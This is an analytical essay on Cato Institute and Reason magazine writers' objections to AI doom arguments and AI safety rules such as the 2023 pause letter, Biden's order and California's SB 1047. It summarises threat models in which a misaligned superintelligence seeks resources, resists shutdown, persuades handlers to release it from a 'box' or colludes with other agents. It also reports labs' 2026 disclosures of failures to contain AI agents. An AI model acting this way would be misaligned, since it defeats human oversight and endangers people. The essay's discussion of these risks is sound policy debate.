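# The Cato Institute and Reason magazine on AI doom and AI safety regulation

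## Cato, Reason and the safety proposals they answered

The Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, D.C., and Reason, a magazine with a circulation of about 50,000, are both libertarian. Libertarians believe government should be small and should leave individuals and markets largely alone. Since 2023, writers at both institutions have applied that view to artificial intelligence (AI), arguing against pausing its development and against most laws meant to prevent AI catastrophe.

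The debate involves two separate claims. The first, known as AI doom, is that advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. The second is that government can do something useful about the danger. Someone can take the danger seriously and still think a pause would make things worse, which was roughly the position of Cato analyst Juan Londoño by 2026.

### The institutions and their authors

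Ed Crane, Murray Rothbard and the industrialist Charles Koch founded Cato in 1977. It is a nonprofit with revenue of about $69 million in 2025. In Cato's *Advancing Liberty*, its management credits donors, whom it calls "Partners", with the growth of its team of scholars. Lanny Friedlander, a student at Boston University, started Reason in 1968. The Reason Foundation, a Los Angeles nonprofit with revenue of about $23 million, now publishes the magazine and asks readers for donations as well as subscriptions. The two institutions have shared some backers, including Charles Koch's brother David, who sat on both boards.

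Neither Cato nor Reason has a single position on AI. Cato prints a disclaimer on its papers that the views are the author's own, and the authors do differ. David Inserra, then Cato's fellow for free expression and technology, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (2024) that fears about AI had reached the point of a moral panic. His main worry was censorship. Londoño wrote in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (2026) that people should take seriously the potential for losing control of the most advanced AI. Timing may explain some of the difference, since Londoño was responding to real incidents during the testing of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

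Jennifer Huddleston has written much of Cato's work on AI policy. She was a technology policy research fellow when she submitted the *Statement of Jennifer Huddleston* (2023) to a Senate forum on AI and elections, and Cato's *Jennifer Huddleston* page now lists her as a senior fellow in technology policy. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst, joined Cato later. The American Spectator's author page *Juan Londoño*, which includes an article from July 2025, still lists him as chief regulatory analyst at the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market advocacy group. Reason's staff writers on the subject are Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent; Liz Wolfe, an associate editor who writes the magazine's morning news roundup; and Jack Nicastro, an assistant editor.

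Reason has also published guests, whose essays are evidence only of what its editors thought worth publishing. One guest, Robin Hanson, is an economist at George Mason University. Another, Neil Chilson, was a senior research fellow at the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University in June 2023, when he and Rinehart answered a federal request for views on AI with *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) AI Accountability Policy* (Chilson and Rinehart 2023). By March 2024 he was head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, another think tank friendly to new technology. Reason identified Brian Chau, who wrote about California's AI bill, as executive director of the Alliance for the Future, a group that campaigns against AI restrictions.

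These writers cite one another. Inserra's paper has 42 notes, and ten of them cite Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a third free-market think tank. Other notes cite Chilson, Chau and Huddleston. So when several of these writers make the same point, they are often repeating one argument, which should not count as several independent judgments.

### The case for AI doom

The leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Engineers train such a system until its behavior scores well rather than writing its goals directly, and good behavior in training does not prove that it has the goals they intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to seek resources and resist shutdown. If it were also far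 more capable than people, it could succeed, and humanity might die out as a side effect, much as farming has wiped out other species without farmers intending it. Nobody could then learn from the mistake and try again. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*).

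Every step in that chain is open to dispute. The last one matters most for understanding the libertarian replies, because many of them rest on the idea that people make technology safe by trial and error.

### The pause letter, the Biden order and SB 1047

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop voluntarily. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but no pause followed. The letter's organizer, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that tech executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

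President Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It had many provisions, including some on jobs and discrimination. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies in a national emergency, to require developers of the most powerful models to notify the government and report the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking one's own system to find weaknesses. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term.

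SB 1047 was a California bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths or damage of $500 million or more. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

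Reason replied to the pause letter almost at once. On March 30, Bailey (2023) called the proposed pause bad and unworkable in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, but granted that some signatories were serious people. The R Street Institute followed in early April with *Stop the AI Pause*.

Cato appears to have published no reply to the letter that spring. Its earliest written text on AI regulation from the period seems to be Huddleston's *Comments Regarding AI Accountability Policy* (2023), dated June 12 and submitted to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department. (A Cato podcast episode in which Huddleston and Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center discussed what would be lost in any attempt to regulate AI is probably a little older.) Huddleston kept to the agency's questions about accountability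 and did not mention extinction, although the extinction statement had come out two weeks earlier. She opposed a single AI regulator, and she opposed licensing for AI developers because she thought it would protect established firms without necessarily making anyone safer. She left room for rules on particular uses of AI likely to cause catastrophic and irreversible harm.

That silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of Huddleston's writing on AI consists of comments, statements and testimony, in which officials choose the topic, whereas Bailey could write about whatever was in the news. Still, for the first months of the public argument over AI doom, the libertarian case came from Reason and R Street, and Cato first contributed a general theory of how to regulate technology.

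### Precaution and the light touch

The theory is mainly about who carries the burden of proof. Under a precautionary approach, a developer must show that a technology is safe before building or using it. Under a light-touch approach, people may build and use it by default, and officials act on specific harms, through existing law where possible. Huddleston objected to licensing because it would treat AI applications as harmful until proven safe. Inserra wanted most of them to be "innocent until proven guilty", and called this "permissionless innovation", a phrase he took from Thierer.

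The contrast between permissionless innovation and precaution is older than the debate over AI doom. *Will the White House's AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?*, published in The Regulatory Review in 2020, illustrated precaution with a ban on facial recognition in public places that European officials were then considering. The dispute over that ban did not involve fears of human extinction.

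"Precautionary" describes some of the three safety proposals better than others. It fits the pause letter best, since the signatories wanted powerful systems only "once we are confident that their effects will be positive". It partly fits SB 1047, which would have required developers to plan for catastrophe and take reasonable care, a much weaker requirement than proving safety. It fits the reporting rules in Biden's order least, because a company could comply and keep building. Inserra nevertheless called the order clearly precautionary, citing a line to the effect that gaining AI's benefits requires mitigating its risks. That line is weak evidence, because one could say the same of cars or medicines. Huddleston made a better argument to a House subcommittee in March 2024. She testified that the order was a shift towards precaution because it gave agencies work that prepared for later regulation.

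Her fullest account of the alternative is a short Cato Institute essay from November 2023. (She writes that Governor Newsom signed a media-literacy bill the previous month, and he signed it that October.) She offers policymakers four principles in the essay.

1. Study existing law before writing new law, and consider removing rules as well as adding them. Laws against fraud and discrimination already apply to people who commit either with AI, so legislators should look for real gaps. Where current rules make a useful product impossible, as they may in health care or finance, she suggests "sandboxes", in which firms can try things out under relaxed rules.

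2. Prevent a patchwork of state and local laws. At least 25 states considered AI legislation in 2023, and Huddleston wants Congress to override state rules that would keep the same product from working across the country. States would keep their traditional roles, including decisions about AI in their own offices. Her model is home-sharing: some states have stopped cities from banning Airbnb but let them go on policing trash and noise.

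3. Prefer education to regulation. People learned to be wary of photographs and video, and she expects them to adapt to AI fakes too, with help from schools and public campaigns. Florida had just required lessons on social media in grades six through twelve, and she thought such programs could expand to cover AI.

4. Look at the government's own conduct. Agencies should use AI where it improves services, and officials should speak of it positively. They should also accept clear limits where civil liberties are at stake, as in law enforcement, and on government access to personal data.

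Huddleston models all four principles on American internet policy in the 1990s. By her account, policymakers presumed that the internet would be free of regulation unless someone showed that regulation was necessary, and the United States flourished while Europe held its own firms back. The second principle also committed her to opposing SB 1047 before Wiener introduced it, because a state law on how companies build AI models is the kind of law she wanted Congress to override.

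In practice, the first step is to ask who is doing the harm. In her Senate statement Huddleston answered that it is often a bad actor using the tool, and in her June comment she pointed out that nobody bans hammers because some people misuse them. The second step is to ask whether a law already covers the harm. If a bank uses an AI model that nobody can interpret to decide who gets a loan, for example, the bank still has to obey lending law, as the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had said. If there is a loophole, legislators can clarify the law. If the harm is still unclear, she would turn to "soft law", meaning voluntary standards and best practices that companies, officials and outside groups work out together. She prefers this partly because of the "pacing problem", which is that AI changes so fast that a fixed rule may be out of date by the time it passes.

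Londoño writes that a light touch means avoiding rigid rules and does not require the administration to do nothing. Inserra would make an exception for autonomous weapons, which he thinks justify extreme caution.

The approach is reasonable for the harms Huddleston had in mind. Someone who commits fraud can be prosecuted, and people who have seen one wave of fake videos will be harder to fool with the next. But the four principles don't address a system that escapes its makers' control without anyone intending it. In that case there may be no bad actor to pursue, and if the doom argument is right, there may be nobody left to adapt. A reader who puts the chance of such an outcome near zero can accept the principles more or less as they stand, but one who puts it at one in ten will want to know what would be done before the first disaster.

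## Why these writers doubt that AI will cause extinction

Ronald Bailey once treated AI doom as plausible. His 2014 review for Reason, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, was largely favorable to *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a machine with human-level intelligence could improve its own software and might become superintelligent very quickly. It would then resist attempts to change its goals, so its makers would get one chance to choose the right ones. For example, a machine told to maximize human pleasure might fill vats with human brain circuits and dose them with chemicals. Bostrom also expected that a superintelligence confined to a "box" would eventually get out because it could persuade its handlers to help.

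Bostrom hoped that everyone would develop superintelligence for the common good, but Bailey thought commercial and national rivalry would probably prevent this. Still, he agreed with Bostrom's central point. He wrote that Bostrom was "most likely right" that people could neither switch off a superintelligence nor change its goals, and had made a strong case that surviving it was "the essential task of our age".

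Nine years later, Bailey was writing about how bad people are at predicting disasters. Neither his March 2023 reply to the pause letter nor the magazine article that followed, *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023), mentions the earlier review or explains the change of tone. The pieces can be partly reconciled, because in 2014 Bailey was judging what would happen once a superintelligence existed, and in 2023 he pointed out that GPT-4 was not one. But he also recommended learning by trial and error "as humanity approaches the moment when software can truly think". According to the view he had once called most likely right, mistakes may become impossible to correct at about that point. He gave a general reason to distrust such forecasts but didn't argue against Bostrom's reasoning.

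### The track record of doomsayers

Bailey's argument can be set out in four steps.

1. Serious, well-informed people have often forecast extinction or mass death.
2. Their forecasts failed.
3. The forecast of AI doom is of the same kind.
4. People should therefore take it "with a grain of salt".

Bailey gives four examples. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell said nuclear war might well end the human race by 2000, and put the odds at three to one against survival. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. Two years later S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, forecast that 75 percent of animal species would be extinct before 2000. And in 2002 the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell predicted a peak in oil production, followed by war, starvation and possibly human extinction. (Bailey dates the predicted peak to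 around 2022 in this article, but to 2006 in his March piece. If 2022 is right, the forecast had barely come due when he counted it as a failure.)

HumanProgress, a website that its *Who We Are* page describes as a Cato Institute project, has republished a harsher version from Pessimists Archive (Human Progress, 2023). The article compares Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known advocate of the doom argument. According to the article, neither man would ever accept a date by which survival would prove him wrong.

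Bailey compiled his examples by looking for false alarms, so they can't show whether false alarms outnumber the dangers people ignored. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded gasoline, which went on to do enormous harm. Someone would have to show that false alarms are more common before using them as a guide, and Alexander doubts that anyone has.

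Russell's forecast has another problem as evidence, because nobody could have recorded it coming true. Bostrom and Max Tegmark, who later organized the pause letter, made the general point in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) includes a toy model of the effect, in which P is the probability that a catastrophe strikes and Q is the probability that humans (or their ancestors) survive it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a catastrophe struck, given that someone is alive afterwards, is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). With made-up values of one-half for P and one-tenth for Q, that is about 9 percent. This is far below the true risk of 50 percent because most of the histories in which a catastrophe struck have no survivors to observe it.

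Philosophers disagree about whether such unobservable histories bias estimates of catastrophic risk. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that they do not. One reason to doubt the bias is that survival is itself some evidence that the risk was low. The objection also does little to weaken Bailey's other examples, since a famine or a wave of animal extinctions would have left many people alive to observe it.

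Humanity's survival can be meaningful evidence against a pessimistic forecast and still leave that forecast plausible. Suppose one hypothetical forecaster in 1963 gives humanity a 25 percent chance of surviving the century, which matches Russell's odds, and another gives it 95 percent. A reader who trusts them equally starts with a weight of 0.5 on each. When humanity survives, the reader multiplies each weight by the probability that forecaster gave to survival, which yields 0.125 and 0.475. Dividing by the total of 0.6 leaves about 21 percent on the pessimist and 79 percent on the optimist.

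The Russell example is little evidence about AI, however. It compares two views of nuclear war, and it bears on Yudkowsky's forecast only to the extent that his forecast shares whatever was wrong with Russell's. Humanity's survival so far is also weak direct evidence against the AI forecast, because most people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, and nearly all who don't, would have expected humanity to be alive before anyone built one.

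Some forecasts also fail because people deal with the danger. According to the HumanProgress article, agricultural efficiency tripled while the world's population doubled, which helps explain why the famines Ehrlich predicted never came. A libertarian can fairly reply that innovation solved that problem, while some of the policies that fear of overpopulation encouraged, such as forced sterilization in India, did terrible harm. This is a better argument than a list of failed predictions because it shows that acting on a mistaken warning can also harm people, but it doesn't show that the warning about AI is mistaken.

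Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes the track-record argument more carefully. It argues that so many people have expected technology to destroy civilization, and these ideas have spread in such similar ways, that some common social pattern is probably involved. It also grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate separately. That seems right, so the track record can justify some initial skepticism but can't replace an examination of the doom argument.

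### Trial and error

Bailey's second argument is about how people learn. The signatories of the pause letter wanted developers to be confident of good effects before building powerful systems, and Bailey thinks that would take "nearly perfect foresight". He notes in his March piece that forecasters also promised Moon colonies in the 1970s and some 10 million driverless cars. Since nobody can see far ahead, developers have to build things, find out what goes wrong and fix it. (Poor foresight is equally a reason to distrust confident predictions that AI will be safe.)

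The main objection is that trial and error only works when people survive the errors. Engineers can learn from a bridge collapse because there are still engineers and other bridges. If a superintelligence took control and could not be switched off, nobody could build a corrected version. Bailey himself relayed this objection in 2014 when summarizing Bostrom.

In 2023, Bailey drew his answer from OpenAI. Sam Altman had written that February that the company hoped to avoid problems it had only one chance to solve, and would release weaker systems first. The idea is to watch how a weak model fails when many people use it, and apply the lessons before building a stronger one. Bailey endorsed this as the usual way new technology develops. He also endorsed the economist Robin Hanson's advice to wait until the ways AI fails are better known. In an essay in *The AI Future* on Cato's website, Kevin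 Frazier (2026) applies a similar idea to policy. He rejects predictions of both certain doom and endless prosperity in favor of "iterative governance".

Gradual release is a serious reply because it would replace one enormous risk with many small ones. It depends on weak models failing in ways that teach people about strong ones, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, doubt will happen. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports their view that an AI people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one able to kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. A model too weak to seize power might behave well only because it has no chance to misbehave.

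Kraus replies that the two authors never explain why there should be such a sharp break between safe and dangerous systems. If abilities grow steadily, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer. If abilities jump, as they did between chimpanzees and humans, methods that worked before might suddenly fail. Neither side has established which will happen. Bailey's argument depends on steady growth, and his only reason to expect it is the way other technologies have developed.

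### Chilson on prediction, steering and markets

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute engages with the doom argument much more directly than Bailey did in 2023. His article *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in Reason's February/March 2026 issue, reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

The book defines intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. Chilson objects that this assumes the conclusion. If intelligence includes steering, then a very intelligent system will try to shape the world by definition, and we have learned nothing about actual machines. The two abilities can exist separately. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without driving the car. Steering also requires feedback, memory, lasting goals and some means of acting. Chilson calls large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, "prediction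 without steering" because they only predict the next item in a sequence.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the definition in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on their book's website, though they don't mention Chilson there. They don't mind if others define intelligence differently, because their claims are about systems that both predict and steer. They also explain that prediction differs from steering because predictions can be checked against reality and goals can't. Training therefore pushes all good predictors towards the same answers, but not towards the same goals. They cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that, roughly, anything pursuing some outcomes over others either wastes resources or acts as if it had probabilities and a "utility function", a measure of how much it values each outcome. Since accuracy constrains the probabilities but the utility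 function can be anything, making an AI more capable will tend to correct its beliefs without correcting its goals.

The two authors think companies couldn't build a superintelligence that only predicts, because very good prediction requires steering. A system trying to predict the physical world may have to design an experiment, then change its plan halfway through because it needs stronger magnets. Chilson answers in his review that this shows only that a system without goals will predict some things less well, and that a weather model able to run experiments still couldn't control the weather. His logic is sound, but companies have strong reasons to want the better predictions and to sell systems that act on them, so developers won't necessarily stop at a harmless predictor, even though one is possible.

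Chilson accepts that companies now build agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. He says the parts of an agent that set goals, plan and act are traditional, readable software, and are therefore "crafted, not grown". This was out of date when he wrote it. Programmers do write the code that connects a model to its tools and limits what it may touch, but the planning comes largely from the trained model, and developers had begun training models specifically to plan. OpenAI said in February 2025 that its Deep Research agent had learned to plan and carry out long searches through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) points out that even ordinary chatbots are trained on human feedback as well as prediction.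 LawAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems cannot act in the world.

Chilson argues that a system can be powerful, poorly understood and beneficial at once. His most distinctively libertarian example is the market. Prices predict scarcity and steer resources to where people value them most. Markets have produced prosperity even though nobody designed the market as a whole or fully understands it. People also grew crops for thousands of years without knowing biochemistry.

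He is right that ignorance of a system's workings doesn't prove it dangerous. If Anyone Builds It also uses the stock market as an example of something that makes predictions within a narrow domain. But markets run on the choices of buyers and sellers, so what they steer towards depends on what people want and can pay for. Markets can't easily do without people, whereas a superintelligence with its own goals might be able to.

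Chilson's last argument is that the world is too complex for anyone to control. Some systems are "computationally irreducible", which means that the only way to learn exactly what they will do is to let them run. He thinks economies and ecosystems behave like this, so a superintelligence would face much the same uncertainty as a human planner. It would also have to deal with markets and societies that respond to what it does. The HumanProgress article makes a related point about chess, which Yudkowsky likes to use as a comparison. A computer can play millions of chess games against itself, but it can't practice in the real world that way.

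These are good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would be all-powerful, but the doom argument does not require it to be. People have driven many species extinct without being able to predict ecosystems, and often without meaning to. The argument depends on how large an advantage an AI would have over those resisting it. Kraus suggests that billions of people, perhaps alongside billions of capable AI agents, might stop any single system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the agents might cooperate with each other instead. Kraus thinks aligning them may be easier than the book assumes, and that even imperfect alignment might prevent widespread collusion. He also argues that tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories would make a takeover harder. His seems one of the more promising objections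 to the book, but it relies on people taking precautions and does not rule out doom in principle.

### The HumanProgress debate

HumanProgress took up extinction again in its newsletter, Doomslayer, in June 2026. Zimet (2026) presents two opposing views in the essay *The AI Debate* and sides with the optimists.

Saul Zimet presents the pessimists' case with Yudkowsky's claim that an AI that neither loves nor hates people could still use their atoms for something else. He also cites Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and the longer people keep drawing, the more likely they are to draw one.

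The optimist, Oxford physicist David Deutsch, says that each white ball "reduces the number of black balls in the jar", because knowledge protects people as well as endangering them. Clothing, houses and hospitals keep people alive in Oxfordshire, where an unprotected person could die of cold on a winter night. More than 99 percent of all species that ever lived are extinct. An asteroid wiped out about three-quarters of the species then alive 66 million years ago, and humans have only recently developed technology that might deflect one. Zimet concludes that humanity is more likely to die from stagnation than from progress, and that an AI strong enough to kill everyone could probably also protect people from countless other threats.

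Zimet concedes more than the optimistic conclusion suggests. He calls the disasters AI critics predict "real possibilities" and says new knowledge will always carry some chance of mass destruction. (He also compares Yudkowsky's fears with those of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, which has no bearing on whether Yudkowsky is right.)

Deutsch's point is a strong objection to giving up technology for good, but a much weaker one to developing a particular technology slowly. As a rough illustration, if an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs comes once in 66 million years, the chance of one in any given century is about 1 in 660,000. Anyone who puts the chance of AI doom at even 1 percent would accept a long delay in asteroid defense to reduce that chance. The order of invention also matters, because a protective technology (a white ball) can only protect people from a destructive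 one (a black ball) if they invent it first.

The two sides differ most deeply over whether intelligence brings good values with it. Zimet thinks that if there are moral truths, a general intelligence should be able to discover them whether it runs on brain cells or silicon, and that anyone optimistic about human intelligence should be optimistic about artificial intelligence too. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that an AI would be able to discover moral truths and still expect disaster, because a system can know what is right without having the goal of doing it. Zimet's essay offers no reason to think that this knowledge would change an AI's goals.

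## Their objections to a pause, the Biden order and SB 1047

Some of the libertarian objections to AI safety policy would still apply even if AI were likely to kill everyone. A pause might fail if China ignored it, however great the danger, and a president can exceed the powers of the office even when acting for a good cause. Other objections, such as the delay in getting AI's benefits, carry much less weight if extinction is at all likely.

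### The pause letter

Bailey discussed the pause as a policy in one short paragraph of his March 2023 piece. He thought a moratorium would delay the "possibly quite substantial benefits" of new AI systems while "doubtfully increasing A.I. safety", and that China was unlikely to agree to it. His July article makes none of these three claims and relies instead on the argument that people are bad at foresight.

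The claim about benefits depends most on doom being unlikely. As a rough illustration, suppose new AI would end all death on the day it arrived, which is far more than Bailey promised. About 60 million people die each year, so about 30 million would die during a six-month delay, or roughly 0.4 percent of the 8 billion people now alive. Even then, someone who counts only living people should accept the delay if it would cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. With more realistic benefits, a much smaller cut would justify the delay.

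Bailey could answer that a six-month pause would not provide even that much safety. This objection holds whether or not doom is likely, and Eliezer Yudkowsky partly shares it, since he thought a pause was too little and wanted to shut the whole field down. Many people who feared AI also expected the labs to need more than six months to prepare their next big training runs. If they were right, the pause would have stopped very little.

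The best reply is that the signatories wanted to stop only the training of systems stronger than GPT-4. Companies could have kept selling GPT-4, and researchers could have kept studying how it failed. If gradual release makes AI safer, as Bailey believed, more time between releases should help too, at least up to a point. He doesn't explain why the pace OpenAI chose was the right one.

China is the hardest problem for supporters of a pause. Bailey added that powerful AI would surely be safer in American and European laboratories than in those under authoritarian governments. This advantage matters a great deal if careful developers can control a superintelligence and careless ones can't. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody can control one, everyone would die no matter who built it first, so the advantage would matter much less.

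Bailey described the proposal as a moratorium imposed by American and European governments, but the letter was addressed to "all AI labs", and its signatories wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors". One commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that no one credible wants the United States to pause alone, and that China has more reason to agree while it is still behind in computing power. A commenter on The Algorithmic Bridge argues that China could not have gained an edge over the West in six months anyway. This second argument applies only to a short pause, which is the kind least likely to make AI much safer. A long pause would need China's agreement and a way to check that everyone was complying.

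Bailey's guess about the Chinese government was reasonable. But Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, report that Chinese technology and policy experts have responded to calls for a slowdown more with skepticism than with outright rejection, much as Americans have. That leaves some room for negotiation, but there is little evidence that it would succeed.

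### The Biden order

A day after Biden signed the order, Bailey criticized it in Reason's *Biden Issues 'A.I. Red Tape Wishlist'*. He wrote that the order amounted to "federal central planning" for AI. He expected its reporting rules to slow safety testing at large companies and drive out smaller ones that couldn't afford the paperwork. He worried more that the rules would grow into something like the Food and Drug Administration's "deadly slow" approval of medicines. He added that foreign developers would be free of the rules and could overtake American ones.

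The rules he had in mind are in section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register 2023). Biden directed the secretary of commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Each company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) and how the company protected them, and hand over the results of red-teaming. Until the government issued guidance on testing, those results included any tests the company had run on whether a model could help make biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

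Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the rules covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The rules also covered clusters whose machines had very fast connections between them and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would need 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the general threshold for models.

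"Central planning" is a poor description of this section, since companies still decided what to build and when to release it. Bailey might have found better support in the rule Commerce proposed in September 2024. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), the reports would help officials decide "whether action is necessary to stimulate development" of such models. Collecting information to steer an industry is at least closer to what he feared.

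His point about small rivals is mostly wrong for general models, because a company that could afford 10²⁶ operations was not small. He also noted that OpenAI, Google and Meta were already red-teaming their models, which suggests that reporting the results would not have been much of a burden. The objection is stronger for biological models, because their threshold was a thousand times lower and the rules could have applied to a university laboratory or a young biotechnology firm.

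As Bailey said, the rules did not bind developers abroad who used their own computers. But section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Like the objection about China, Bailey's worry about foreign rivals does not depend on doom being unlikely. But it is weaker against the order than against a pause, because filing a report delays a developer far less than a six-month halt would.

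Biden's order never led to the drug-style approval scheme. Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, and its proposed rule would have made them report every quarter. Quarterly reporting was a heavier burden than a single survey, but companies still did not need permission to release a model. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), less than fifteen months after it was signed, which was too soon to prove that it would never have led to licensing. Two days after the signing, Wolfe (2023) had pointed out in *Safety First* that a new president could undo it. Even Trump's own 2026 order on advanced AI stops short of formal licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

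Bailey did welcome one clause, which directed the Department of Homeland Security to "modernize immigration pathways" for AI experts. He thought such immigrants raised employment and growth and sped up American technological progress. Someone who expects AI doom might dislike the clause because of that faster progress.

### Huddleston on presidential power

In her House testimony of March 21, *White House Overreach on AI*, Huddleston (2024) objected to how Biden had acted as well as to the policy. She argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act for national security crises, and that Biden had used it to regulate a new industry when there was no such crisis. She warned that once a president claims such a power, Congress finds it hard to take back, and a later president may use it for different ends. She added that Biden could not excuse the order by saying that Congress had neglected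 AI, because members had introduced numerous bills and held many hearings.

This is one of the best libertarian objections, partly because it would hold even if doom were likely. As Huddleston says, people who like the policy should still worry about how Biden made it. Someone who thinks AI could give its controllers enormous power has an extra reason to oppose letting one official decide who may build it.

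The Commerce Department answered in its 2024 notice that the Act lets a president collect information to study whether American industry can support national defense. It argued that the military and its suppliers would need to know which models were reliable and secure. That makes the reporting rules look closer to an ordinary use of the Act than Huddleston suggested, though it would not justify letting the government forbid a model. Her point about Congress is also weaker than it sounds, because a bill that Congress is still discussing doesn't protect anyone.

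Huddleston also got an important detail wrong when she testified that developers would have to submit to "government run" red-teaming. Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of tests, but it did not put the government in charge of running them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance for the tests. Biden separately told the Department of Energy to develop its own tools for evaluating models, which may explain the mistake, but that instruction did not require companies to hand over their models.

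### SB 1047 and open models

Reason's main objection to SB 1047 was that it would discourage companies from releasing open models, whose files anyone may download, run and modify. *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation*, from August 2024, argued that developers would be liable for what strangers did with their models, and would need "superhuman foresight" to prevent it. It said developers would therefore keep their models closed, which would hurt startups and researchers who depended on open ones.

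Some of the article's details don't match the bill that passed. Legislators amended it on August 19 and 22, according to LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), so Reason was probably describing an earlier draft. The right-hand column below uses the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Reason's description | Final bill |
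|---|---|
| Developers are liable for harm from copies, including modified ones | Developers must take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, including from many kinds of copies |
| Developers certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury | A senior officer signs a yearly statement of compliance, with no perjury clause |
| Outside audits begin in 2028 | Outside audits begin on January 1, 2026 |
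| Developers report every safety incident within 72 hours | The deadline remains, but does not cover incidents that affect only copies outside the developer's control |
| "Critical harms" is a vague catch-all | The term covers mass-casualty weapons, and cyberattacks or crimes by AI that cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage, plus "other grave harms" of comparable severity |

Under SB 1047, a covered model had to cost more than $100 million to train and use more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model (adjusted it by training it on more data) became the developer of a new one if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The fine-tuning rule answered a fair complaint about a May draft. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), that draft would have left a model's original maker responsible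 however much someone else altered it.

The bill is less clear about cheaper changes. The final definition of a "derivative" covers unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. But among fine-tuned copies below the computing threshold, it seems to include only those that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. That looks like a drafting mistake, given that Brookings reports people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Even if such a copy was not a derivative, a court might have found that the original model had "materially enabled" the harm, so a developer could not have been sure of escaping liability.

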